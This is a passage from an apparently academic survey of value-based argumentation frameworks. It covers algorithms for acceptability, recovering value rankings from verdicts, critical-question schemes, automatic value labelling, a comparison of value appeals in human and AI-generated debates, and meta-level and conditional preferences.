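3. The proponent asserts t2, which attacks e1, and so places traffic above economics. The only other traffic argument, t1, attacks nothing, so the opponent has no reply.

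The certifying path is s1, s2, e2, e1, t2 (a, b, d, c, f in Kim and colleagues' labels). The preferences stated along it give the only ranking under which s1 is accepted.

To test whether every audience accepts an argument, Kim and colleagues remove all arguments with its value and look for certifying paths for its attackers. The removal corresponds to the least favourable audiences, which rank that value last and so ignore attacks from arguments with that value on arguments with other values. For example, the only attacker of t1 is s1. Once the traffic arguments are removed, nothing attacks e1, so the proponent of s1 loses at the third step, which confirms that every audience accepts t1.

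Finding a path is hard in general because the proponent may have several replies, and one that works now may conflict with one needed later. This problem disappears if the arguments fall into two groups with no attacks inside either, because all the proponent's arguments then come from the same group and cannot attack one another. Kim and colleagues give a fast algorithm for such frameworks, provided that at most two arguments share each value.

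They also prove a result without that limit on sharing, using an extended graph that links two arguments if one attacks the other or if they have the same value. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and the extended graph of the city dispute has treewidth 2. If the extended graph's treewidth stays within a fixed bound, the time needed to decide either kind of acceptability grows only in proportion to the size of the framework.

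The bound is restrictive because the extended graph links every pair of arguments that share a value. If *m* arguments share a value, the treewidth is at least *m* − 1. In a debate with forty arguments and five values, at least eight arguments must share a value, so the treewidth is at least seven. The result is therefore most useful for frameworks with many values and only a few arguments for each. It also relies on a very general theorem about logic and graphs, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting algorithm could be much improved.

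### Debates with few values

Most debates that people have modelled contain many arguments and few values, so the hardness results matter little for them, because those results describe what happens when the number of values can grow without limit. With five values, at most 120 quick calculations determine the exact status of every argument, however many arguments there are. Kim and colleagues call checking every ranking of ten values impractical, but an hour of computing would be acceptable before a decision about a city's roads, though too slow for a system that has to answer during a conversation.

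Many rankings also give identical verdicts, because whether an attack succeeds depends only on how the audience orders the two values involved. Rankings that differ only over values with no attacks between them therefore need not be checked separately. Kim and colleagues use this fact in their proof about treewidth, where they represent a ranking by how it orders each conflicting pair of values. If the conflicts among ten values form a tree, there are nine such pairs and only 2⁹ = 512 cases to check, instead of more than three million. Dividing values more finely increases the number of rankings. The later version of Hal's case treats each person's life and wealth as separate values, which raises the number of values from two to four and the number of rankings from two to twenty-four.

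Researchers have also looked for algorithms that work well on typical frameworks. Dunne, in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, observes that both problems remain hard to solve efficiently even when the network of attacks is severely restricted. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that, by studying which values conflict instead, he identified a large class of frameworks that a computer can handle quickly. Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson, in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation*, tested methods designed for average cases and found signs that they outperform naive ones. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe later algorithms by the same three researchers, which use extra labels for the status of arguments, abandon unpromising lines of search early, and choose the next argument to examine by a rule meant to reach an answer sooner. The worst cases remain hard, but real debates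 are unlikely to resemble logic puzzles built to be difficult.

### From a verdict back to a ranking

So far the ranking has been the starting point. One might instead know what someone accepts and want to infer how they rank the values, perhaps to predict their next choice or to find an argument that would persuade them. If we know the complete set of accepted arguments, two observations are enough:

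- If one accepted argument attacks another, the attack has failed, so the target's value ranks above the attacker's.
- Every rejected argument has at least one accepted attacker whose value does not rank below its own.

Suppose an audience in the city dispute accepts s2, e2, t1 and t2. It accepts both e2 and s2 even though e2 attacks s2, so it must rank sustainability above economics. It rejects e1, which only t2 attacks, so it must also rank traffic above economics. The other rejected argument is s1, which s2 defeats under any ranking. These verdicts leave the order of sustainability and traffic open, so two complete rankings fit.

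Bench-Capon and colleagues give an algorithm of this kind whose running time grows with the square of the number of arguments. When a rejected argument shares its value with an accepted one, the algorithm as printed checks that some accepted argument could defeat the rejected one, but fails to record the preference that this defeat requires. Given the red and blue chain and the accepted set {A, C}, it returns no preferences, although an audience that prefers blue accepts {A, B}.

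We can fix this by building the ranking from the top. At each stage we may add a value if no other unplaced value has to rank above it, and if each rejected argument with that value has an accepted attacker whose value is the same or already placed. If values remain but none can be added, no complete ranking fits. Adding a value never makes it harder to place another, so we can add the available values in any order, and the procedure remains fast.

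This problem is easy, even though finding an audience for a single argument is hard, because a complete verdict specifies the status of every other argument, which we would otherwise have to guess. A failed search for a ranking therefore does not show that the individual arguments in the set are indefensible, since the set may only lack an argument that defends the others.

Several rankings can fit one verdict because we can infer from a verdict only the preferences that affect it. In the city dispute, six rankings lead to only three sets of accepted arguments. With Coleman's three arguments about Hal, both rankings lead to the same set, so agreeing with Coleman doesn't show whether someone puts life before property. To find out, we would also have to ask about Christie's reply, because the two rankings then give different verdicts on compensation.

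Sometimes no ranking fits a person's verdicts. For example, no complete ranking makes the charge for driving into the city centre acceptable, yet someone could sensibly support it if they think the buses and reliable deliveries are large benefits and the costs to shops and poorer drivers are small. When no ranking can be recovered, the person may therefore be weighing the size of the benefits and costs, which the value labels leave out.

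### Positions and the dialogues that produce them

People often enter a debate knowing some of the conclusions they want but not how they would rank the values. Bench-Capon and colleagues follow Searle in holding that people usually form their preferences through practical reasoning rather than having them beforehand. Their example is a politician drafting a manifesto, who must include the arguments for certain core objectives and exclude any argument for raising taxes. They divide the arguments into desired, optional and rejected ones. A position contains all the desired arguments, none of the rejected ones, and only those optional arguments that help to defend the desired ones. There must be at least one audience for which no argument in the position defeats another, and for which the position's arguments defeat any outside argument that defeats one of them.

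A dialogue builds the position. The proponent starts with the desired arguments and, if any of them attack each other, states preferences that make those attacks fail. The opponent then names arguments that defeat something in the position. The proponent tries four kinds of reply, starting with the one that limits later replies least:

1. Add an optional argument that is sure to defeat the attacker and does not conflict with the position.
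2. State a preference that makes the attack fail.
3. Add an optional argument and state the preference it needs to defeat the attacker.
4. Add an optional argument that conflicts with the position, and state preferences that make the conflict harmless.

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that whenever the proponent wins a dialogue, the result is a position, and that if any position contains the desired arguments, some dialogue will find one. In their example, with eight desired arguments and five values, the dialogue produces preferences compatible with only three of the 120 complete rankings.

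The four-argument version of Hal's case illustrates what we can and cannot learn from such a dialogue. Suppose someone wants to accept A, that Hal was justified, and reject D, Christie's argument about poverty, but is undecided about the other two. The opponent raises B, the argument from Carla's property rights. The proponent adds C, that compensation would respect those rights, because it has the same value as B and so is sure to defeat it. The opponent then raises D, which attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so the proponent has to rank property above life to keep C.

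But the proponent could have answered B at the start by ranking life above property, which would have protected A without C. The same wishes are therefore compatible with opposite rankings, and the rule about which reply to try first decides which ranking emerges. The resulting position also leaves out D, which is allowed because a position only has to be defensible and need not contain everything its ranking supports. But every audience accepts D, since nobody has attacked it, so someone who adopted this ranking would be committed to D, the argument about poverty that they set out to reject.

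### Recovering preferences between arguments

Other researchers have studied the same inverse question for preference-based frameworks, where the unknown is an ordering of the arguments themselves. Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, set out to list every set of preferences that would produce a given extension. They compare only arguments linked by an attack and distinguish three cases:

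- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one and no other accepted argument answers it, the accepted argument must rank higher.
- If an accepted argument attacks a rejected one that does not attack it back, the accepted argument must rank at least as high.
- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one but another accepted argument answers it, the two can stand in any order.

Their example is unrelated to Hal's case and has five arguments. A and C both attack B, C and D attack each other, and D attacks E. For the extension {A, C, E}, C must rank above D. A and C may each rank above or equal to B, and E may rank above, below or equal to D. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sets of preferences. For {A, D} there are only four, which leave the order of B and C open because neither is accepted.

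The method misses half of the solutions in this example, although Mahesar and colleagues offer a proof that it finds them all. It requires both A and C to defeat B, when one defeat is enough. B may rank above C if A still defeats B, or above A if C still defeats B. Including these cases raises the total for {A, C, E} from 12 to 24, whether we delete or reverse attacks on preferred arguments. The method can also produce preferences that no ordering satisfies. If two accepted arguments, K and L, both attack the same two rejected arguments, M and N, it allows K to rank above M, M to equal L, L to rank above N, and N to equal K.

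The number of combinations grows exponentially. In Mahesar and colleagues' experiments, listing them became impractical beyond 12 arguments for grounded extensions and 16 for preferred and stable ones. A second algorithm chooses at random wherever the rules allow several options and returns a single set of preferences. In tests with up to 60 arguments, its average running time never exceeded a millisecond. One set may be enough to show that a verdict is defensible, but it is weak evidence of what a particular person prefers when dozens of other sets fit equally well.

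Finding out whether any ordering fits is much easier than listing them all. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, prove that a computer can settle this in polynomial time for each of the four reductions. Their verdicts label every argument accepted, rejected or undecided, and an ordering fits if the verdict matches one of the complete extensions it allows. When no argument is undecided, the conditions are short:

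| Reduction | When some ordering fits the verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete | Every rejected argument has an accepted attacker, and attacks between accepted arguments form no cycle |
| Reverse | No accepted argument attacks another, and every rejected argument attacks an accepted one or has an accepted attacker |
| Keep | The plain framework already allows the verdict |
| Keep and reverse | The same as for reverse |

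Keeping attacks adds no new verdicts, because preferences then affect only mutual attacks, and settling one can only select among verdicts that were already possible.

A verdict can therefore reveal which reduction someone uses. In the earlier two-argument example, where Y attacks X and X does not attack Y, only deletion can explain accepting both, and only keeping and reversing can explain leaving both undecided. (Zaninotto and colleagues' example for deletion labels Y undecided, but nothing attacks Y, so it has to be accepted.)

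They also prove that the plain framework already allows any verdict available under both deletion and reversal. So at most one of these rules can explain a verdict that the plain framework doesn't allow. A judge who holds both that Hal may take the insulin and that doing so wrongs Carla cannot be reversing attacks, whatever the judge's preferences. Verdicts can therefore be evidence of how people treat overridden objections as well as of what they prefer. Zaninotto and colleagues propose studying people to find out when each reduction describes their reasoning.

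## Attaching values to arguments

In every example so far, somebody had already decided which value each argument promotes. Bench-Capon's definition records these decisions in the function *val* but contains no rule for making them. If the decisions are wrong, a correct calculation will still give the wrong verdicts.

### A scheme for arguing about what to do

Value labels can come from the way people justify their actions. The philosopher Douglas Walton described a common pattern: I have a goal, this action would achieve it, so I ought to do it. Walton treats the conclusion as a presumption that stands until someone raises a relevant question that the speaker cannot answer.

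Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, object that "goal" is ambiguous here. They imagine someone in Liverpool whose friend is in London and about to leave for Australia. The person might catch the 1.30 train to be in London by 4.30, to see the friend, or because friendship requires a farewell. Each justification leaves different alternatives open. Someone who only needs to be in London could drive there, and someone who wants to see the friend could go straight to the airport. If the point is friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

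Atkinson and her co-authors therefore separate the results of an action from the goal and the value, and justify an action as follows:

- In circumstances R,
- we should do action A,
- to reach new circumstances S,
- which will realise goal G,
- which will promote value V.

The last line labels the argument with a value, so the value comes from the person who makes the argument. The scheme also has a negative form, in which we should not do A because it would demote V. A negative argument is also labelled with V, since accepting it protects V.

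The scheme has sixteen critical questions, and *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) adds one about the choices of other people. The table groups all seventeen by the kind of dispute they start.

| Dispute | What an opponent can ask | Value of the resulting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as described? Are they possible? Is the action possible? | Fact |
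| Consequences | Will the action have the stated results? Are those results possible? Do they include the goal? Can anyone achieve the goal? Could other people's choices lead to a different result? | Fact |
| Alternatives | Could another action bring about the same results, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Does this action rule out another that would promote a different value? | The value that the alternative promotes |
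| Values | Does the goal promote the stated value? Is that value worth promoting? Does the action have a side effect that demotes the same value, demotes another value or promotes another value? | For side effects, the value affected |

Suppose that a school starts at eight and its governors are considering a change:

- M (learning): Many pupils arrive tired, so the school should start at nine. They would then sleep longer and be alert in lessons, which would promote learning.

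Opponents can turn their answers to the critical questions into attacks on M:

- N (fact): Pupils would simply go to bed an hour later.
- W (income): Some parents would have to start work later and would lose an hour's pay.
- T (learning): The later finish would leave no time for after-school tutoring.

N is the objection that the change would not have the stated result. It has the value "fact", so it defeats M for every audience until someone answers it, perhaps with evidence that pupils at a neighbouring school slept longer after a similar change. W concerns a side effect that demotes income, so it defeats M unless the audience ranks learning above income. T concerns a side effect that demotes learning, which is also M's value, so T defeats M under every ranking, even if only three pupils attend the tutoring.

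The same thing happens in a medical example that Atkinson and colleagues use. One software agent recommends aspirin to prevent blood clots, and another replies that aspirin could cause an ulcer in a patient with a history of gastritis. Both arguments carry the value "safety", so the reply succeeds no matter how the two risks compare in size. The agents have functions that score how far an outcome promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1, but they use only the sign of the score when they construct an argument.

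Questions about alternatives cause a different problem. Suppose someone proposes setting less homework, which would also let pupils sleep longer, and the governors will adopt only one of the two measures. The two proposals attack each other, and both promote the same value, learning, so ranking the values cannot settle which to adopt, just as it could not settle the dispute between Hal and Carla when both lives counted as one value. Atkinson and colleagues overlook such cases when they write that an ordering of the values always yields a unique preferred extension.

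Some answers to the questions challenge the justification for an action but agree with the action itself. A governor might challenge M's justification but support the nine o'clock start because pupils would no longer walk to school in the dark. If we recorded this as an attack on M, an audience that ranked safety above learning would reject M because of an argument that supports its conclusion. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave challenges to the motive for an action out of their framework for the speed-camera debate.

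Disputes about whether a goal promotes its stated value are harder to classify. The 2006 paper groups them with disputes about "what is true", but a year later Atkinson and Bench-Capon wrote that such disputes reveal a difference in how people value states of affairs. The choice matters because an attack labelled as fact succeeds for every audience. That label is right for a dispute about whether alert pupils learn more, which is an empirical question. But if someone says that a compulsory later start promotes freedom, the dispute is partly about what freedom means, and neither side should win it by calling its own view a fact.

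No value label suits the objection that a value is not worth promoting. Bench-Capon's framework assumes that everyone accepts all the values, so the parties have to settle this objection before they build the framework. Atkinson and colleagues recommend resolving disagreements about facts and the terms of the discussion before turning to choices.

### Arguments with several values

An action often serves more than one value, as the nine o'clock start serves both learning and safety. Atkinson and colleagues have the speaker make a separate argument for each value, "for simplicity". The framework evaluates these arguments one at a time. If the governors rank income first, learning second and safety third, the objection about lost pay defeats both arguments for the change. A governor with this ranking might still think learning and safety together outweigh an hour's pay, but the framework cannot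 combine the two values.

Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, allow an argument to promote several values, or none if its only role is to attack other arguments. A ranking of the values then no longer determines which arguments an audience prefers. They distinguish three meanings that "learning is preferred to income" could have:

1. Every argument from learning is preferred to every argument from income.
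2. At least one argument from learning is preferred to every argument from income.
3. Every argument from learning is preferred to at least one argument from income.

The first meaning, which Bench-Capon's framework uses, cannot be satisfied when an argument promotes both values, because that argument would have to be preferred to itself. The second and third can allow such an argument, but usually many orderings of the arguments satisfy them. For the second, Kaci and van der Torre choose the "optimistic" ordering, which places each argument as high as the stated preferences allow. For the third, they choose the "pessimistic" ordering, which places each argument as low as possible.

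The two orderings can lead to different decisions. Suppose that the governors hear three arguments:

- M (learning): Start at nine, because rested pupils learn more.
- K (learning and income): Keep the eight o'clock start, because with a later finish older pupils would miss evening classes and lose their evening jobs.
- F (income): Start at nine, because bus fares are lower after the morning peak.

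K attacks both M and F, and each of them attacks K.

| Ordering | If learning ranks higher | If income ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | M above K and F; accept M, F | F above M and K; accept M, F |
| Pessimistic | M and K above F; accept M, F or K | K and F above M; accept M, F or K |

The optimistic ordering ranks K by the less important of its two values, and the school starts at nine whichever value comes first. The pessimistic ordering ranks K by the more important one, which leaves both options open. The optimistic result is odd. If learning ranks higher, K loses because it includes a second reason. With evening classes as its only reason, K would have been level with M and the governors would have had a choice.

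The orderings also differ in how they rank arguments that promote neither of the values compared. The optimistic ordering places them level with the preferred arguments, and the pessimistic ordering places them at the bottom. Kaci and van der Torre show that neither ordering always leads to more accepted arguments.

Some rankings of values cannot be turned into an ordering of the arguments. Another of Kaci and van der Torre's examples has three values, ranked first, second and third, and three arguments. One argument promotes the first and second values, another the first and third, and the last the second and third. No ordering of the arguments satisfies this ranking under any of the three meanings, even though the ranking looks consistent. Kaci and van der Torre then treat the three arguments as equal, so the ranking has no effect.

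A simpler rule would compare arguments by the most important value each promotes, and break ties by the next most important. Kaci and van der Torre mention the first comparison, without the tie-break, as one of many "ad hoc" solutions. The full rule gives an answer for every complete ranking, and never ranks an argument lower for promoting an additional value. But two lesser values still cannot outweigh a greater one, so the rule does not help the governor who wants to count learning and safety together.

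### Which values are on the list?

Someone also has to decide which values can be used as labels. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard this as part of formulating the problem, and most researchers draw up a new list for each problem. For the puzzle about a farmer who has to take a chicken, some seeds and a dog across a river in a small boat, Atkinson and Bench-Capon list four values: keeping the chicken, keeping the seeds, making progress and enjoying the dog's company. These values suit the puzzle but would not help in a debate about tax.

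Some researchers have tried general lists instead. Van der Weide and colleagues used the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence here means care for people close to us, and universalism means concern for all people and for nature. Bench-Capon used Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from bodily needs such as food, through safety, belonging and esteem, to self-fulfilment. Maslow ordered these needs by which ones people usually try to meet first, but an audience may rank them differently when deciding what a society should do.

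A general list of values makes debates comparable, so a ranking inferred from one dispute can help predict the verdict in the next. The list also stops people from inventing a value to suit their case. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon find that a very general list often suits a particular problem badly. In the case of Hal and Carla, for example, saving Hal's life falls under Schwartz's value of security, which includes health. Carla's property might fall under power, which includes wealth, or also under security. If a modeller chooses security for both, all four arguments in the version with Christie's reply have the same value. Every attack then succeeds, and every audience concludes that Hal was wrong to take the insulin, because no audience can rank life above property.

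### Automatic labelling

Labelling by hand is slow, so software that could do it would be convenient for long debates. Computational linguists have worked on automating it since 2022, when Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published a collection of arguments labelled with the values behind them. In 2023, teams competed on a larger collection in a shared task called ValueEval. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) explains that the earlier collection was extended because it was small for training a model and because 95% of its arguments came from the United States.

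Researchers still disagree about what a correct label is. *Whose Values?* (2025), which measures the values expressed in social media posts, criticises earlier work for assuming that each text has one unambiguous "ground truth" label. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) likewise says that labels depend on the annotator and the context. It adds that most systems predict each value separately or arrange the values in a rigid hierarchy, and so make little use of the relations between values in Schwartz's theory.

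Disagreement about labels is a bigger problem for value-based argumentation than for most uses of these systems. Bench-Capon's audiences may rank the values differently, but they all share a single function *val*. One governor may hear the objection about parents' pay as an appeal to income, and another as an appeal to fairness, because the parents who lose pay are the poorer ones. If both rank fairness first, learning second and income third, only the second governor will reject the change. To represent this disagreement, the framework would have to give each audience its own labels, and the verdicts would then depend on how each audience labels the arguments as well as how it ranks the values.

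*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a more accurate labeller. A language model first copies out the premises in each speech, and the program pairs each premise with the claim the speaker's side is defending. A second component scores every pair from 0 to 1 on each of Schwartz's ten values, using human-labelled arguments as examples where it can find them. The program averages the scores over repeated runs and scales them to add up to one. An argument might end up with 0.6 for security, 0.3 for benevolence and 0.1 for tradition.

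To check the labels, Li and colleagues had people annotate a sample from 50 debates. Three annotators read each argument, and a value counted as correct if at least two of them chose it. The labeller found 91% of these values, and 74% of the values it assigned were correct. The harmonic mean of these two figures, called F1, is 0.82. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model asked to label the arguments directly, had an F1 of 0.64.

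This is a clear improvement, but about a quarter of the labels are still values that most annotators did not see in the argument. The test also allows each argument several correct values, so it does not measure how often the labeller identifies the main one, which a framework with one value per argument requires.

### Values in human and AI debates

Li and colleagues used the labeller to compare human debates with debates written by AI systems. They took one human debate on each of 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates. Five systems produced debates on the same topics: R-Debater, a system built for debating, and the general-purpose models DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude-3.6 Sonnet. The AI debates matched the human ones in sides, language and order of turns, and roughly in length.

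The human debates activated 4.88 of the ten values on average, where a value counts as active if it receives at least 5% of the total weight in a debate. The averages for the AI systems ranged from 5.4 to 5.6. The larger difference lay in how speakers distributed the values within each turn, which Li and colleagues measure by entropy. If *p*(*v*) is the share of the weight that value *v* receives, the entropy is

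*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where the sum runs over the values with a positive share. Using natural logarithms, a turn that appeals to a single value has entropy 0. An 80–20 split between two values gives 0.50, an even split gives 0.69, and ten equal shares give the maximum of 2.30. Entropy therefore rises both when a speaker appeals to more values and when the weight is more evenly spread among them.

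Human turns had an average entropy of 1.25, while the AI systems averaged between 1.47 and 1.55. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even split among 3.5 values for humans and 4.3 to 4.7 for the AI systems. The gap was about as large after Li and colleagues adjusted for length, repetition, vocabulary and the number of arguments.

Over whole debates, the difference in entropy was much smaller, at 1.65 for people and 1.71 to 1.76 for the AI systems. This fits another finding, that the values in human speeches changed more from turn to turn. A person may concentrate on dignity in one speech and on community in the next, while an AI system mentions a similar mixture each time. On topics that were themselves about values, the pattern over whole debates was less consistent, and GPT-5.4 and Claude had slightly lower entropy than people.

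Li and colleagues also asked 120 current and former members of university debating teams to judge the debates without being told who had produced them. In pairwise comparisons that involved a human debate, the judges chose the human debate as the more focused in 74% of cases. They could also answer "no clear difference", which counted for neither side. The judges did not find the AI systems unclear, and on a seven-point scale they rated the clarity of GPT-5.4's values at 6.01, against 5.77 for the human debaters. Hiding the source may not have removed all bias, because the judges rated the human debates as by far the most human-like, and many of them may have guessed which ones people had written.

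These results do not show that diffuse appeals make a debate worse. Li and colleagues point out that high entropy may reflect an inclusive argument that considers many perspectives. They did not test whether a focused debate is more persuasive or leads judges to better decisions. They also did not record which arguments attack which or ask judges to rank the values, so we cannot tell from the study whether diffuse appeals would change any verdict in a value-based framework.

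### From a spread of values to a single label

The study also does not show whether individual arguments are diffuse, because it reports entropy only for turns, for each side and for whole debates. A turn with one argument that appeals only to learning and another that appeals only to safety has the same entropy, 0.69, as a turn with two arguments that each appeal equally to both. Only the first turn would be easy to represent with one value per argument.

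If an argument's weight is spread over several values, the simplest solution is to keep only the value with the largest share. This works when one value has 80% of the weight. When the leading values have 30% and 28%, a small error by the labeller can change the label, and therefore which audiences accept the argument. A careful analyst would repeat the calculation with the second value as the label and report any verdict that changed.

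Another solution is to split a diffuse argument into several, one for each value, as Atkinson's scheme does. This favours speakers who mention many values, so debaters who knew this would have a reason to add more. Suppose that a proposal faces one unanswered objection, which has a value of its own. If the proposal appeals to a single value, it survives in half of the possible rankings. If it appeals to four values and we split it into four arguments, the objection defeats them all only when its value ranks above all four, which happens in a fifth of the rankings. In the rest, at least one argument for the proposal survives, even if three of the four appeals were only passing remarks.

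The critical questions offer some protection, because an opponent can ask whether the proposal would really promote each value. The opponent can ask this only if the speaker has stated the goal that connects the action to the value, so a debate might require speakers to complete the scheme for every value they claim. People may find this difficult. Atkinson and colleagues wrote a program that let two people argue using the scheme, and concluded that casual users would struggle because they needed to know the underlying theory to choose the right attack. An AI system could probably complete the scheme without much trouble, but its opponent or the judge would still have to check the labels it chose.

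## Arguing about rankings and combining them

In a value-based framework, the parties can argue about everything except the ranking of values, which each audience brings with it. If two people rank equality and enterprise differently, the framework represents their disagreement but gives neither of them a way to argue for their ranking. A judge told that higher taxes are right for people who put equality first could fairly object that the dispute was about whether to put equality first.

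People argue about rankings and sometimes change them. Someone might say that the government should put equality first because it won an election on a promise to do so, and an opponent might reply that it made the promise before a recession. Modgil observes in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* that information about preferences is often uncertain and conflicting, and so is itself open to argument.

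### Attacks on attacks

Modgil's extended frameworks keep Dung's arguments and attacks, and also allow an argument to attack another attack. An argument that X is preferable to Y attacks Y's attack on X. If two arguments express opposite preferences between X and Y, the definition requires them to attack each other.

Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, give the example of a conversation about the weather in London:

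- A: Today will be dry, because the BBC forecast sunshine.
- B: Today will be wet, because CNN forecast rain.
- C: The BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.
- D: Statistics show that CNN is more accurate than the BBC.
- E: A comparison based on statistics is more rigorous than one based on instinct.

A and B attack each other. C attacks B's attack on A, while D attacks A's attack on B, so C and D also attack each other. E attacks C's attack on D, so D defeats C. D then cancels A's attack on B, and B defeats A. The only preferred extension is {B, D, E}, and the ranking of the two broadcasters comes from arguments within the debate.

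In an extended framework, whether one argument defeats another depends on the set *S* of arguments being examined. X defeats Y relative to *S* if X attacks Y and no member of *S* attacks that attack. If Y does not attack X and *S* contains an argument for preferring Y to X, then *S* may contain both X and Y. Extended frameworks therefore delete an overridden objection's attack but keep the objection, as Bench-Capon's rule does.

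### The tax quarrel in both forms

To the two arguments of the tax quarrel, H for higher taxes and L for lower taxes, an extended framework can add the two possible preferences and a reason for one of them:

- Q: Equality matters more than enterprise.
- N: Enterprise matters more than equality.
- M: The government won the election on a promise to reduce inequality, so it should put equality first.

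Q attacks L's attack on H, N attacks H's attack on L, and Q and N attack each other. Without M there are two preferred extensions, {H, Q} and {L, N}. The stalemate remains, but each position now includes the preference it depends on. M attacks N's attack on Q, which leaves {H, Q, M} as the only preferred extension. Where this example has M, Modgil and Bench-Capon's own example has an "audience argument" that simply states the ranking the audience has chosen.

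They also show how to turn such a framework into a plain one, in which arguments attack only other arguments. For each attack of X on Y, they add the arguments "X is not accepted" and "X defeats Y". X attacks "X is not accepted", which attacks "X defeats Y", which attacks Y. A preference that used to attack the attack of X on Y now attacks the argument "X defeats Y". The tax quarrel grows from five arguments to thirteen, which we can evaluate in the usual way:

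1. Nothing attacks M, so we accept it. M defeats "N defeats Q".
2. Q has no other attacker, so we accept Q, which defeats "L defeats H" and "Q is not accepted".
3. H has now lost its only attacker, so we accept H, which defeats "H is not accepted".
4. "Q defeats N" has no attackers left, so we accept it and reject N.
5. "H defeats L" has now lost both its attackers, N and "H is not accepted", so we accept it and reject L.

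With N and L rejected, we also accept "N is not accepted" and "L is not accepted". The result contains H, Q and M, as before, together with four arguments that record how they came to be accepted. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that the rewriting never changes the status of an original argument, provided that the framework divides into levels, with ordinary attacks staying within a level and attacks on attacks coming from the level above. Algorithms and proof methods for Dung's frameworks then apply directly. Their *Metalevel Argumentation* extends the approach to preference-based frameworks and to joint attacks by several arguments.

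If the rewritten framework includes an audience argument for every possible ranking, an argument is objectively acceptable exactly when it belongs to every preferred extension of that framework. At least one audience accepts the argument exactly when it belongs to at least one of those extensions.

This answers the judge's complaint only partly. The parties can challenge a ranking by attacking M, and if they disagree about whose ranking should count, they can add a further level and argue about that. But at some level they will run out of replies. If one side's last argument is unanswered, it decides the matter, however weak it is. If each side's last argument attacks the other's, the framework again has two preferred extensions. Extended frameworks therefore postpone the point at which argument stops, which is useful when people have reasons for their rankings that they have not yet stated.

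An argument about a ranking also needs to specify whose ranking it concerns. M may be a good reason for the government to put equality first, but not for a voter who opposed the promise. Adding M to a framework meant to represent voters would make it look as though people who prefer enterprise had lost an argument.

### Rankings that depend on circumstances

Someone might rank equality above enterprise in normal times and the reverse in a recession. *Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran, 2022) represents such views by giving every set of arguments its own preferences. A set is an extension if it passes Dung's test under its own preferences.

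Suppose we add to H and L an unattacked argument U that the economy is in recession. The set {H, U} fails the test, because accepting U puts enterprise first and L then defeats H. The set {L, U} passes. If someone refutes U with better figures, equality comes first again and H wins. A dispute about a fact can therefore change the ranking, whereas in Bench-Capon's framework it can only change which arguments survive under a given ranking.

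Bernreiter and colleagues' main example is a murder with two suspects. If only the first suspect has a motive, that favours the first suspect's guilt. If only the first has an alibi, that favours the second's guilt, and alibis matter more than motives. In the example, the first suspect has both. An extended framework handles this awkwardly. The motive and the alibi support opposite preferences, so they have to attack each other even though one person can easily have both, and the modeller has to add another argument for the combination. With conditional preferences, the detective accepts the motive and the alibi together, and the rule for that combination favours the second suspect's guilt.

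Bernreiter and colleagues also consider a different definition of a preferred extension, under which a position is acceptable if no larger set passes the test set by that larger set's own preferences. The detective could then accept the motive, blame the first suspect and leave out the alibi, because adding it would change the preferences and make the position fail. This seems a good reason to avoid that definition, since nobody disputes the alibi. Under their main definition, a position fails if it could be enlarged while its current preferences are held fixed. The detective's position fails because the alibi could be added.

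With conditional preferences, a framework may have no preferred extension under the main definition, although Dung proved that a plain framework always has one. Suppose that Trevor prefers the train whenever he settles on the plane to Paris, and the plane whenever he settles on the train. Each choice makes him prefer the other, so no preferred extension exists. According to the later journal version, *Abstract argumentation with conditional preferences*, deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension of such a framework is also harder, on standard assumptions, than deciding whether some audience accepts it in a value-based framework.

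The same article describes a more compact way to represent every audience. It uses one argument for each combination of a value and a position, such as "equality comes second", instead of one for each ranking. Five values then need 25 extra arguments instead of 120.

In *Abstract Argumentation Framework with Conditional Preferences*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues leave the attacks unchanged and use conditional preferences to select among the extensions of the plain framework. If a customer prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, these preferences narrow the four possible menus to meat with red and fish with white. A preference applies only when both menus being compared meet its condition, so these two preferences do not decide between meat and fish.

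### Persuasion and deliberation

Who may settle the ranking depends on the purpose of the discussion. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish persuasion from deliberation. In persuasion, the person being persuaded supplies the ranking, because people accept an argument only if it succeeds under their own ranking. The persuader may need to discover that ranking, and may have to leave out the arguments that convinced the persuader. If no available argument works, the persuader must try to change the ranking before returning to the original claim. In deliberation, no party can set the ranking for the others, so the parties must also find one that everybody can accept.

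In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon models persuasion as a game in which a defender states a claim and a challenger attacks it. A challenger who would otherwise lose may declare a preference that makes one of the attacks fail, but must then stand by that preference and everything it implies. The defender may not declare preferences. A challenger who is free to choose any ranking can therefore resist every claim that is not objectively acceptable.

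A challenger who also has a claim of their own to protect has less freedom. In the version of Hal's case with arguments A to F, suppose the defender wants to establish A, that Hal was justified, and the challenger wants to establish C, that compensation would respect Carla's rights. The challenger can protect C from Christie's argument about poverty only by ranking property above life. But then C also defeats the argument that Hal endangered Carla, so the challenger has to accept A. Likewise, the defender cannot keep A without accepting C.

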